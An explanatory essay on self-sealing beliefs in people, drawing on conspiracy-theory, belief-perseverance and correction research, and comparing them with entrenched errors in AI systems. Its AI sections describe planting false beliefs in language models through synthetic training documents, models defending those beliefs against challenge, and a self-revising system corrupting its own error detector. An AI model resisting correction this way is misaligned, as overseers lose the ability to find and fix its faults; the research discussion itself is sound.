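# Self-sealing beliefs in people and entrenched errors in AI systems

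## What is a self-sealing belief, and why compare an AI system to one?

A self-sealing belief is one whose holder explains away the evidence against it, or counts that evidence in its favour. For example, someone becomes convinced that a friend is secretly angry, asks about it, and hears "No, not at all." Most people would take the answer as evidence, perhaps weak, that nothing is wrong. But a person with a self-sealing belief thinks that an angry friend would say exactly that, and leaves the conversation more certain that the friend is angry.

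Psychologists and philosophers have looked for self-sealing beliefs mainly in conspiracy theories, religious movements and pseudoscience. AI systems learn from examples and from grades, and sometimes do the grading themselves. They can be wrong, as people can, but it is harder to say whether they can be wrong in a way that defeats correction. The human cases give a first idea of what to look for.

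The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, call a theory self-sealing when the arguments that make it plausible also make it hard for outsiders to rebut or even question. Someone who believes that powerful people are hiding the truth will expect them to deny it, and may suspect anyone who repeats the denial of being their agent or dupe. Ordinary misinformation lacks this feature, so a government can dispel it more easily by publishing credible information. They add that sealing is a matter of degree, and believers may still respond to contrary evidence, even from a source they distrust. Some of the believers' resistance is also reasonable, since real conspirators do hide things.

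Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief self-sealing. In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano argues that it is the way a person holds the belief, so two people could share a theory and only one of them be closed to evidence. Other philosophers put more weight on the structure of the theory.

### Immunizing strategies and epistemic defence mechanisms

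Boudry takes the structural approach in a chapter of *Here be Dragons* (2011) that grew out of a paper with Johan Braeckman. They distinguish two ways of protecting a belief system from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a feature of the system's own structure that has the same effect.

Astrologers who word their horoscopes vaguely are using an immunizing strategy, because nothing in astrological theory calls for vagueness. Freud's doctrine of resistance is a defence mechanism, because it follows from psychoanalytic theory itself. According to psychoanalysis, everyone struggles to keep certain wishes out of consciousness. People will therefore object to a theory that exposes those wishes, and their objections will look to them like rational arguments. This lets a psychoanalyst who accepts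 the doctrine read any criticism of psychoanalysis as a symptom that confirms it.

Boudry and Braeckman sort both kinds of protection into five types:

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation and moving targets | The claim has several readings, and its defenders settle on whichever one fits | Readers match Nostradamus's verses to events afterwards and treat the rest as still to come |
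| Postdiction and feedback loops | Believers infer an unseen cause from its effects, and only after the event | A ritual that fails shows only that somebody performed it wrongly |
| Conspiracy thinking | Believers attribute contrary evidence, or disbelief itself, to the forces that the theory describes | A writer on alien abductions explains the thin evidence by saying that aliens implant false memories |
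| Changing the rules of play | Defenders reject the standard by which critics would test the claim | Alternative therapists say that each patient is unique, so that comparing groups of patients proves nothing |
| Invisible escape clauses | Defenders add a hidden factor that fits the pattern of failure | Parapsychologists blame failed experiments on "negative psi" from sceptical onlookers |

Strategy and mechanism are often hard to tell apart. Some parapsychologists say that psychic powers are elusive by nature and fade under testing. Boudry points out that it is unclear who has the authority to decide whether this is an excuse for failed experiments or part of the theory itself. An excuse can also become doctrine if defenders repeat it for long enough.

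Boudry also argues that believers need not plan how they protect a belief, although words like "strategy" and "evasion" suggest cunning. The protection can come from the way the ideas fit together. If so, a system's structure could deflect correction even if the system has no wish to defend itself. The distinction between strategy and mechanism has a rough counterpart in AI. A model might write an excuse on the spot, or the protection might lie in how its developers built and trained it, with no excuse appearing anywhere.

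### Three places where correction can fail

Contrary evidence can stop affecting a belief at any of three points, and this can happen at one without the others. Identifying the point helps when comparing people with AI systems.

The believer may reinterpret the evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people held that no plane had hit the Pentagon. Sunstein and Vermeule describe conspiracy theorists who came to accept that this was false but concluded that the government must have planted the no-plane story to discredit the other theories. They kept their belief in a conspiracy. This relies on an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that people can blame when a prediction fails. Scientists use auxiliary hypotheses too, as when they suspect a faulty instrument before they doubt a well-tested law.

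The believer may instead distrust the corrector, meaning any person, tool or process that could show the belief is wrong. When the magazine *Popular Mechanics* published a rebuttal of theories about the attacks, some conspiracy theorists responded that one of its reporters, Ben Chertoff, was a cousin of the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, and was spreading disinformation for him. The two may have been distant relatives but had never met. A reader who accepts the accusation can dismiss the rebuttal without reading it.

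Finally, something may control which evidence reaches a person or how that evidence is judged. Leaders of closed groups sometimes keep their followers away from outside information. The therapist who rules out group comparisons controls how evidence is judged, by deciding in advance that a certain kind of result cannot count. Control of the evidence can be enough to sustain a belief without any bad reasoning. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that many conspiracy theorists respond quite sensibly to the few sources they have, but suffer from a "crippled epistemology", in which a person knows very little and most of it is wrong.

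Research on defensiveness more generally has produced a similar division. In *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning*, Gillespie (2020) groups the ways people resist unsettling ideas into avoiding them, delegitimizing them and limiting their impact. Gillespie defines these tactics by what people can be observed saying and doing, and sets aside unconscious defences. This suits the study of AI, where behaviour is easy to record and claims about an unconscious would be guesswork.

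### How a learned AI system works

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas an older kind of program followed rules that a programmer wrote. The main example is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

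The computation depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. First, a training program runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next words, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then refine the model in a phase called post-training. Improvements in AI increasingly come from this phase, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

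In much of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks attempts against an answer key, or another AI model. If the grader mistakenly gives an attempt a high score, training makes similar attempts more likely too.

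In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and only its context changes. The context is all the text available to the model, including its instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own earlier replies. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and can influence it. A user who corrects a model changes only the context. The correction may last for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't carry over to the next one unless the system saves a note or the developers train the model on the exchange.

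### In what sense a model can hold a belief or an error

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. One modest view, interpretationism, is that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a version of this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

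Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This was the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j* they assumed a simple rule:

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). The number β*ⱼ* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and together with α*ⱼ* it determines how strong the belief must be for "yes" to be the more likely answer. A value of *z* can fit a model's answers only if the model has a consistent view of the case, and for the most capable models one did fit. When Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of these models' answers and used it to predict the others, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of correct ranking, where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models' answers were much less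 predictable.

That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of capable models, at least for one-off questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder do not claim it settles the philosophical dispute. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a stricter standard. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists their conditions as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model does not meet that standard just by stating an opinion when asked.

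A model's beliefs can also differ from one conversation to another. With two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several chains of thought about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which chain of thought preceded the answer. This is a reason to distinguish a belief in the weights, which carries over to every conversation, from a belief produced by one context.

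In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false beliefs in a language model, including that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). They generated about 40,000 documents, including textbooks and news articles, from an imaginary world in which the claim was true, and trained the model on them. For comparison, they put false claims into the context of the same model without the extra training. Both methods affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, but they differed in how well the false claims held up when challenged.

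Slocum and colleagues then told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Beliefs from the context often gave way, but most of the trained-in beliefs survived, and the models often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the imaginary world. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on an intermediate method, which trains a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt supplies. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those from prompting alone, but gave way under repeated pushback more than beliefs trained directly into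 the weights.

The experiments show that a model can hold a false belief in much the way it holds ordinary knowledge. They do not show that the belief is self-sealing, because a model should also defend a true belief against a clever opponent, and firmness looks much the same in both cases. An error in an AI system may be a wrong answer or a value that its developers did not intend. It becomes an entrenched error if it survives the processes meant to remove it, or if those processes make it stronger.

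### The worry about systems that revise themselves

People usually correct a model from outside, by finding a fault and retraining it. But an AI system can also help to revise itself, for example by choosing training data or grading the answers from which its successor will learn. Such a system needs an error detector, some part that judges whether its own beliefs, answers or values are mistaken, and a revision can alter that detector too. Suppose the model with the false belief about cakes grades recipes for the next model. It marks 350 °F as wrong, and the next model learns from the marks and finds no mistake when it checks its own recipes. The system can no longer detect the error by checking itself, although nobody had a motive to protect it.

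How serious this is depends partly on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. It also depends on which basin of attraction the system starts in. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which repeated revision ends in the same place. The hope is that a partly corrigible system starts in a basin that leads to good behaviour, so that successive revisions remove its remaining faults. A damaged error detector could put it in a different basin, where each revision makes the fault harder to find.

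## Do people keep beliefs after the evidence for them is gone?

People can also keep an error that nobody has a motive to protect. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for continuing to hold a belief after learning that the evidence that produced it was worthless. How far someone should change their mind is clearer here than in most disagreements, because a person whose belief rested entirely on made-up evidence should return to what they believed before seeing it.

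### The suicide-note experiments

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave false feedback on an unfamiliar task to 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates in two experiments. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. According to *Belief Perseverance*, an entry on the persuasion website Changing Minds, a third of them were told they had got 10 of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. The experimenters had assigned these scores at random, and later told participants so in a debriefing.

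The participants understood and accepted the debriefing. But those who had heard that they did well still predicted better future scores for themselves, and rated their ability higher, than those who had heard that they did badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, made the same mistake about the person they had watched. Hurt or flattered pride can't fully explain the mistake, since the observers hadn't received scores themselves.

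A fuller debriefing worked much better. When the experimenters also told participants about belief perseverance and how it might affect them, the participants' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared.

### Explanations that outlive the evidence

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) proposes that a belief can survive the loss of all its evidence because people explain what they observe, and the explanation continues to support the belief by itself. The paper gives the example of a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in a certain region. If the fossils that prompted the idea turn out to be worthless as evidence, the reasons for living there, such as good hunting, still seem as convincing as before.

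The experimenters tested this with the question of whether people who take risks make better firefighters, on which few students would have strong views. Each participant read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. In half of the booklets the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and in the other half he preferred cautious ones. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Finally, the experimenters told most participants that the cases were fictitious, and said they did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter.

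For one measure, participants predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer five new questions about risk. The scores below, from the second of two experiments, are the percentage of risky answers participants expected from successful firefighters minus the percentage they expected from unsuccessful ones. If the debriefing had worked completely, the two debriefed groups would have had about the same score.

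| What participants did after reading the cases | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured the cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no debriefing | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then received the debriefing | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Received the debriefing without writing an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

On this measure, the debriefing removed a little over half of the gap among participants who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth among those who had written one beforehand. Each group had just ten people, so the exact proportions mean little, and the results were less clear on the other two measures. Together, though, the three measures showed that some belief survived the debriefing, and that more survived in people who had written an explanation.

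The participants in Anderson and colleagues' study seem to have believed the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately, and none suspected another trick. But they thought the debriefing had little bearing on the real relationship between risk-taking and success, which still seemed obvious to them. One participant, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the experimenters that they would never convince anyone of the opposite, although other participants were already convinced of it.

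Keeping part of such a belief can be reasonable. A fictitious case might remind someone of real firefighters they have known, or draw their attention to a cause they had overlooked. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that random assignment had led people to opposite conclusions, which couldn't both be right.

Later studies of debriefing have mostly found that a bare retraction doesn't completely undo the effect of false information. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 373 students a short video of a theft, then asked some of them leading questions that contained false details. One question mentioned a woman's red jacket, although the jacket was grey. About a week after a standard debriefing, some students still gave the false details. In a second study, with 439 people, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named and described the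 false details.

This was a test of memory, so it doesn't directly replicate the suicide-note experiments. People can also keep a false memory while believing it less. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which Otgaar and colleagues led people to "remember" a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up, and another 38% kept some of the memory but believed it less than before. Only one person still both remembered the ride and believed in it. Children may be harder to correct. In an earlier study by Otgaar's group, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory, such as choking on candy or boarding a UFO, after debriefing.

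Feelings can also persist after a correction. Miketta (2018) found in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* that people who received false negative feedback felt worse for a day or longer, even though they had learned it was false.

### Motivated reasoning and biased assimilation

Participants in the firefighter experiments had little reason to prefer one answer, but people often do. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion by something other than evidence, such as a wish that the conclusion were true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a research review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one.

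Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. Their motive influences which memories they search for and which rules of inference they apply, and they may not notice this influence. In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while the men's coffee drinking made no such difference. Other experiments showed the limits of this influence. Students who had learned that extraverts do better academically came to see themselves as more extraverted, but the introverts among them did not start to think of themselves as extraverts.

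It is hard to prove that a motive is influencing someone's reasoning. A heavy coffee drinker may know more people who drink coffee and are healthy, and a reasoner with no motives would also take that into account. Kunda knew of this objection, which psychologists had debated for years, and argued that motives work through ordinary reasoning instead of replacing it.

The same difficulty affects the best-known experiment on how people judge unwelcome evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. Lord and colleagues switched the methods so that each supported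 deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better done, whichever method it had used, a pattern called biased assimilation. They also said reading the two studies had strengthened their original views. If they were right about this, giving both sides the same mixed evidence drives them further apart.

The first result has held up better than the second. Lord and colleagues had asked students how much their views had changed, which people are not very good at judging. When Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), students again favoured the study that supported their views, and many again reported that their views had hardened. But measurements of their views before and after did not show the same general hardening. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal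 Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock used much larger samples and randomly assigned people to different evidence. On the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, people with opposing views generally moved in the direction of the evidence they had read.

People can judge a study unfairly and still learn something from it. The right instruction can also make them judge more fairly. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) that asking students to be fair and unbiased had little effect. It helped much more to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

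### "When Prophecy Fails"

The most famous story of a belief that grew stronger after its prediction failed comes from the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 they and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from aliens. The messages predicted a great flood on 21 December and a rescue by flying saucer beforehand. Neither came, and early that morning Martin reported a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood was no longer necessary.

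*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the committed members kept their faith after the prophecy failed and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Members had given up a great deal for the prophecy, and admitting that they had done so for nothing would have been painful. Winning converts would make the belief feel more secure.

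Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, some newly unsealed, and concluded that its central claims were false and that the three psychologists knew it. The group had sought converts for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had sent editors letters about the prophecy. The book says no editor published the first letter, but Kelly found it in a UFO magazine from September 1954. The researchers' notes from before the 21st describe followers trying hard to convince visiting teenagers that they were among the few who would survive.

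The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry", and Riecken encouraged this. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, then went outside and asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech about having given up too much to doubt, which became a prime illustration of dissonance. Riecken came back in and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Elsewhere, another observer faked messages from aliens for one of the believers.

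The group dissolved soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. New followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the prophecy.

The archive makes the book's account very hard to accept, but it doesn't show that everyone lost their faith in the way Kelly suggests. *When Prophecy Fails* attributed the group's break-up partly to legal trouble. Martin left Chicago under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children. A group might scatter under such pressure whatever its members believed. Kelly also found no record that the Laugheads recanted, and relies partly on their later silence about the prophecy.

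Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from aliens, so they seem to have given up the prophecy but kept the larger belief it came from. Laughead said that perhaps only their spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also a way to reinterpret a failed prediction.

Other groups don't fit Festinger's prediction well either. Hardyck and Braden studied Pentecostals whose predicted apocalypse did not come in the early 1960s, and did not find the drive for converts that Festinger expected. Balch and colleagues found that a failed prediction shrank a Baha'i group and weakened its members' conviction. Some scholars of religion, including Melton and Dawson, have argued that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that groups that survive are easier to find and study than those that collapse. Of five groups that Melton had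 cited as survivors, two, including Martin's, fell apart immediately, another lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

### Does acting against a belief change it?

Martin's group was only one source of support for dissonance theory. Most came from laboratory experiments, especially a procedure called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to argue for a position they oppose. The experimenter reminds some participants that they are free to refuse and instructs the others to do it. According to the theory, those who agreed freely should feel more dissonance, because they can't tell themselves they had no choice, and should shift their attitudes further toward the position they argued for.

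Many of the early experiments were small. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper asked students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus to write about it. Each condition had only ten students, yet the reported difference was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the usual size of an effect in social psychology.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Attitudes did not differ significantly between people who had a free choice and people who had little choice, but they did differ significantly between people who had argued against their own view and people who had written on a neutral topic. This may be because people partly persuade themselves when they write arguments, whether or not they feel free to refuse. That would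 resemble the firefighter experiments, where writing an explanation made a belief harder to remove.

A commentary by Cyrus-Lai and colleagues discussed what to conclude from a failed replication. Replying for the replication team in *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) agreed that the result does not disprove dissonance theory. The team had wanted to know whether one major procedure was reliable, and any single design would have had limitations. This is fair, but the result still seriously weakens the case for the theory, because induced compliance was its most common test and an earlier comparison had found larger effects with it than with several other dissonance procedures.

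### The backfire effect

A correction backfires if it makes people believe the false claim more strongly. Backfiring would be the clearest experimental sign of a self-sealing belief, and for some years many people thought it was common. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles containing misleading political claims. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion of 2003. Some students also read a correction citing an official report that Iraq had no such stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it.

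The evidence was mixed even then. In a second round with different wording, the correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, but a correction about the effects of tax cuts did. A correction of a claim liberals might like, about limits on stem cell research, did not backfire among them.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and chose many issues that sharply divided Americans. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people who saw a correction held more accurate beliefs. This was often true even of people whose own political side had made the false claim.

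Nyhan and Reifler then studied corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 election campaign, working with Wood and Porter. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), they reported that corrections made even Trump's supporters more accurate about the facts but had little effect on how they felt about him. A correction can change what a person believes about the disputed fact without changing their wider views, much as Martin gave up a prophecy but still believed in the aliens.

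### How well corrections work

A correction that doesn't backfire may still do very little. In a 2023 meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, Chan and Albarracín examined how well corrections of false claims about science worked among about 60,000 participants. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.43. They concluded that such corrections were not successful on average, but the margin is wide enough to include a moderate benefit as well as none. The analysis was disputed in 2025. They also found that corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue was not politically polarised.

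Greenspan and Loftus similarly conclude from earlier research that retractions usually reduce people's reliance on false information without eliminating it, and that they work least well in areas such as politics. It helps to repeat the retraction, warn people about false information, and offer another account of what happened. If explanations sustain discredited beliefs, another account could help by replacing the old explanation.

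Ordinary human beliefs resist change but are seldom self-sealing. People usually move in the direction of a correction, though often less far than they should, and even some believers in conspiracy theories change their minds. The experiments are a limited guide to the most stubborn cases because they report averages, so a few people whose beliefs hardened could go unnoticed among many who became more accurate. Most of the experiments also last less than an hour and use a single correction, whereas a committed believer may have spent years preparing answers to critics with the help of friends who share the belief.

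## Do conspiracy theories and closed ideologies shut out correctors?

Friends who share a belief can supply answers to its critics and reasons not to listen to critics at all. On two accounts, conspiracy theories and closed ideologies resist correction because of whom believers trust. The accounts differ on what should happen when a believer meets good evidence from outside.

### Few sources, or distrusted ones

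Sunstein and Vermeule took the phrase "crippled epistemology" from the political scientist Russell Hardin. People can't personally check most of what they believe, so they rely on what others tell them. Someone whose few sources all agree has little reason to doubt them.

That agreement may rest on almost no evidence. In Sunstein and Vermeule's example, Andrews guesses that a conspiracy caused some deaths. Barnes has no firm view and goes along. Charleton has some evidence against the theory but assumes that Andrews and Barnes had reasons for it, and goes along too. A newcomer now hears three people agree, although their agreement comes only from Andrews's guess. Others in the group may hide their doubts to avoid looking like dupes.

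Distrust also tends to spread. Anyone who thinks American officials destroyed the World Trade Center and covered it up must suppose that the official commission, congressional leaders, the FBI and the news media either took part or were fooled, which leaves few correctors. Sunstein and Vermeule proposed "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups to bring in information that members would not otherwise hear, but this would also give members a real reason to suspect that the government was manipulating them.

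The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that new information helps only some groups. An epistemic bubble is a social network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, as when people get their news from friends who share their politics. An echo chamber is a community that discredits outsiders in advance and requires its members to accept the beliefs that justify this distrust. Members of an echo chamber may hear plenty of outside views, so Nguyen thinks that data showing liberals and conservatives visiting the same news sites are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

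Some echo chambers turn disagreement into support through what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. A leader tells followers that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs. When outsiders do, followers hear only what they expected, and the leader's prediction comes true. Nguyen gives the real example of Pizzagate, a theory that prominent Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members of his online forum decided he was a paid actor and that the plot was real.

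Nguyen thinks people in echo chambers can be rational and care about the truth. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, for example, would have been right to distrust most people. But if Nguyen is right, showing contrary evidence to people in an echo chamber will either do nothing or strengthen their beliefs. Nguyen's argument relies on examples and on a study of conservative talk radio by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, so it doesn't show how many believers it applies to.

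### Are some people more closed than others?

Other psychologists have looked for traits that make people resist correction. Arie Kruglanski introduced the idea of a need for closure, a desire for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early answer and then stop considering others. Conspiracy theories offer definite answers, so we might expect them to appeal to these people.

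The evidence linking the need for cognitive closure to conspiracy belief is weak. Leman and Cinnirella (2013), in *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure*, found no relationship, but their sample of 30 people could easily have missed a moderate one. According to *Gathering, processing, and interpreting information about COVID-19*, several studies found weak correlations at best, but a clearer link appeared when a conspiracy explanation was readily available. The link should therefore have been clear during the pandemic, when conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were all over social media. Yet *The usual suspects* reports that need for closure correlated with two other measures of conspiracy belief but not significantly with belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

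The psychologist Leor Zmigrod and colleagues measured rigidity by giving people tasks instead of asking them to describe themselves. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* describes the tasks. In one, people learn a rule for sorting cards and must notice when it changes and adapt. In another, they look for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "worm", "shelf" and "end". Zmigrod reports in *Cognitive flexibility and religious disbelief* that strong nationalists tended to do worse on both tasks. Committed supporters of a political party, whether liberal or conservative, were also less flexible than moderates.

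The importance of rigidity is harder to judge. *Pandora's Box*, a journal column, describes a Cambridge study in which 37 cognitive tasks and 22 personality surveys predicted people's ideologies 4 to 15 times better than demographic facts did. But even a modest predictor would do many times better than demographic facts if those facts predicted very little. The ratio also partly reflects the personality surveys, and Zmigrod and colleagues note that measuring cognitive style by self-report can make effects look bigger than they are in behavioural tests.

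The direction of causation is also uncertain. Rigid people may be drawn to strict ideologies, or years of following one may make people more rigid. The review *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs* finds little research on how rigidity contributes to such beliefs. A correlation between rigidity and extreme views also doesn't show how a believer would respond to a good counterargument.

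### Arguing with an AI about a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested conversations with an AI on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They suspected earlier corrections had failed for being too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and people who share a theory may have quite different reasons for believing it.

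Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo received this description and rating and was told to argue against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

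In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both were drops of about 20% from the treatment group's starting level. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first study after ten days and two months, belief had not risen significantly. Participants also became slightly less confident in conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

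The conversations worked less well on people who considered the theory central to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, the difference from the control group was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. People with little trust in institutions or in AI also lowered their belief, but by less than others did. These participants are the most like the members of Nguyen's echo chambers, yet on average they did not ignore the evidence or become more certain.

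A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. This suggests that the model wasn't simply talking people out of whatever they had said, although there were too few such cases to be sure.

### Why the conversations worked

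In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when the AI only offered information without trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

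Many believers therefore seem never to have heard a good answer to their own reasons, perhaps because those reasons vary so much from person to person. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues collected the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Sixty percent of the claims came from just one participant each, so a leaflet could answer only the common ones.

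Questions, as well as facts, may weaken such beliefs. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* offered no facts and asked people about their reasons and doubts. Belief in conspiracy theories fell, but people who reflected on ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, lost about as much confidence in those, so this kind of reflection lowers confidence in a belief whether or not it is wrong.

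Most other attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs have achieved much less. Lukasz Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Interventions that checked specific claims and matched the person's own beliefs could be about twice as effective. Stasielowicz judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. He adds in Eric Dolan's PsyPost article, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026), that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking.

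By the same measure, Costello and colleagues' two studies had effects of 1.15 and 0.79. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's effect, because everyone in those studies began above the midpoint of the scale. Their ratings therefore varied less than a general sample's would, so the same drop in points equals more standard deviations. Even so, a drop of 12 to 17 points after eight minutes is large for this field.

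### Does it matter who the corrector is?

Someone who accepts Nguyen's account could reply that these believers had learned to distrust journalists, scientists and officials, but not yet chatbots. If so, they listened to the AI when they would not have listened to a human expert.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people talked with GPT-4o, 506 of them about a conspiracy theory and the rest about another belief that experts reject. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and what participants were told about their partner made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

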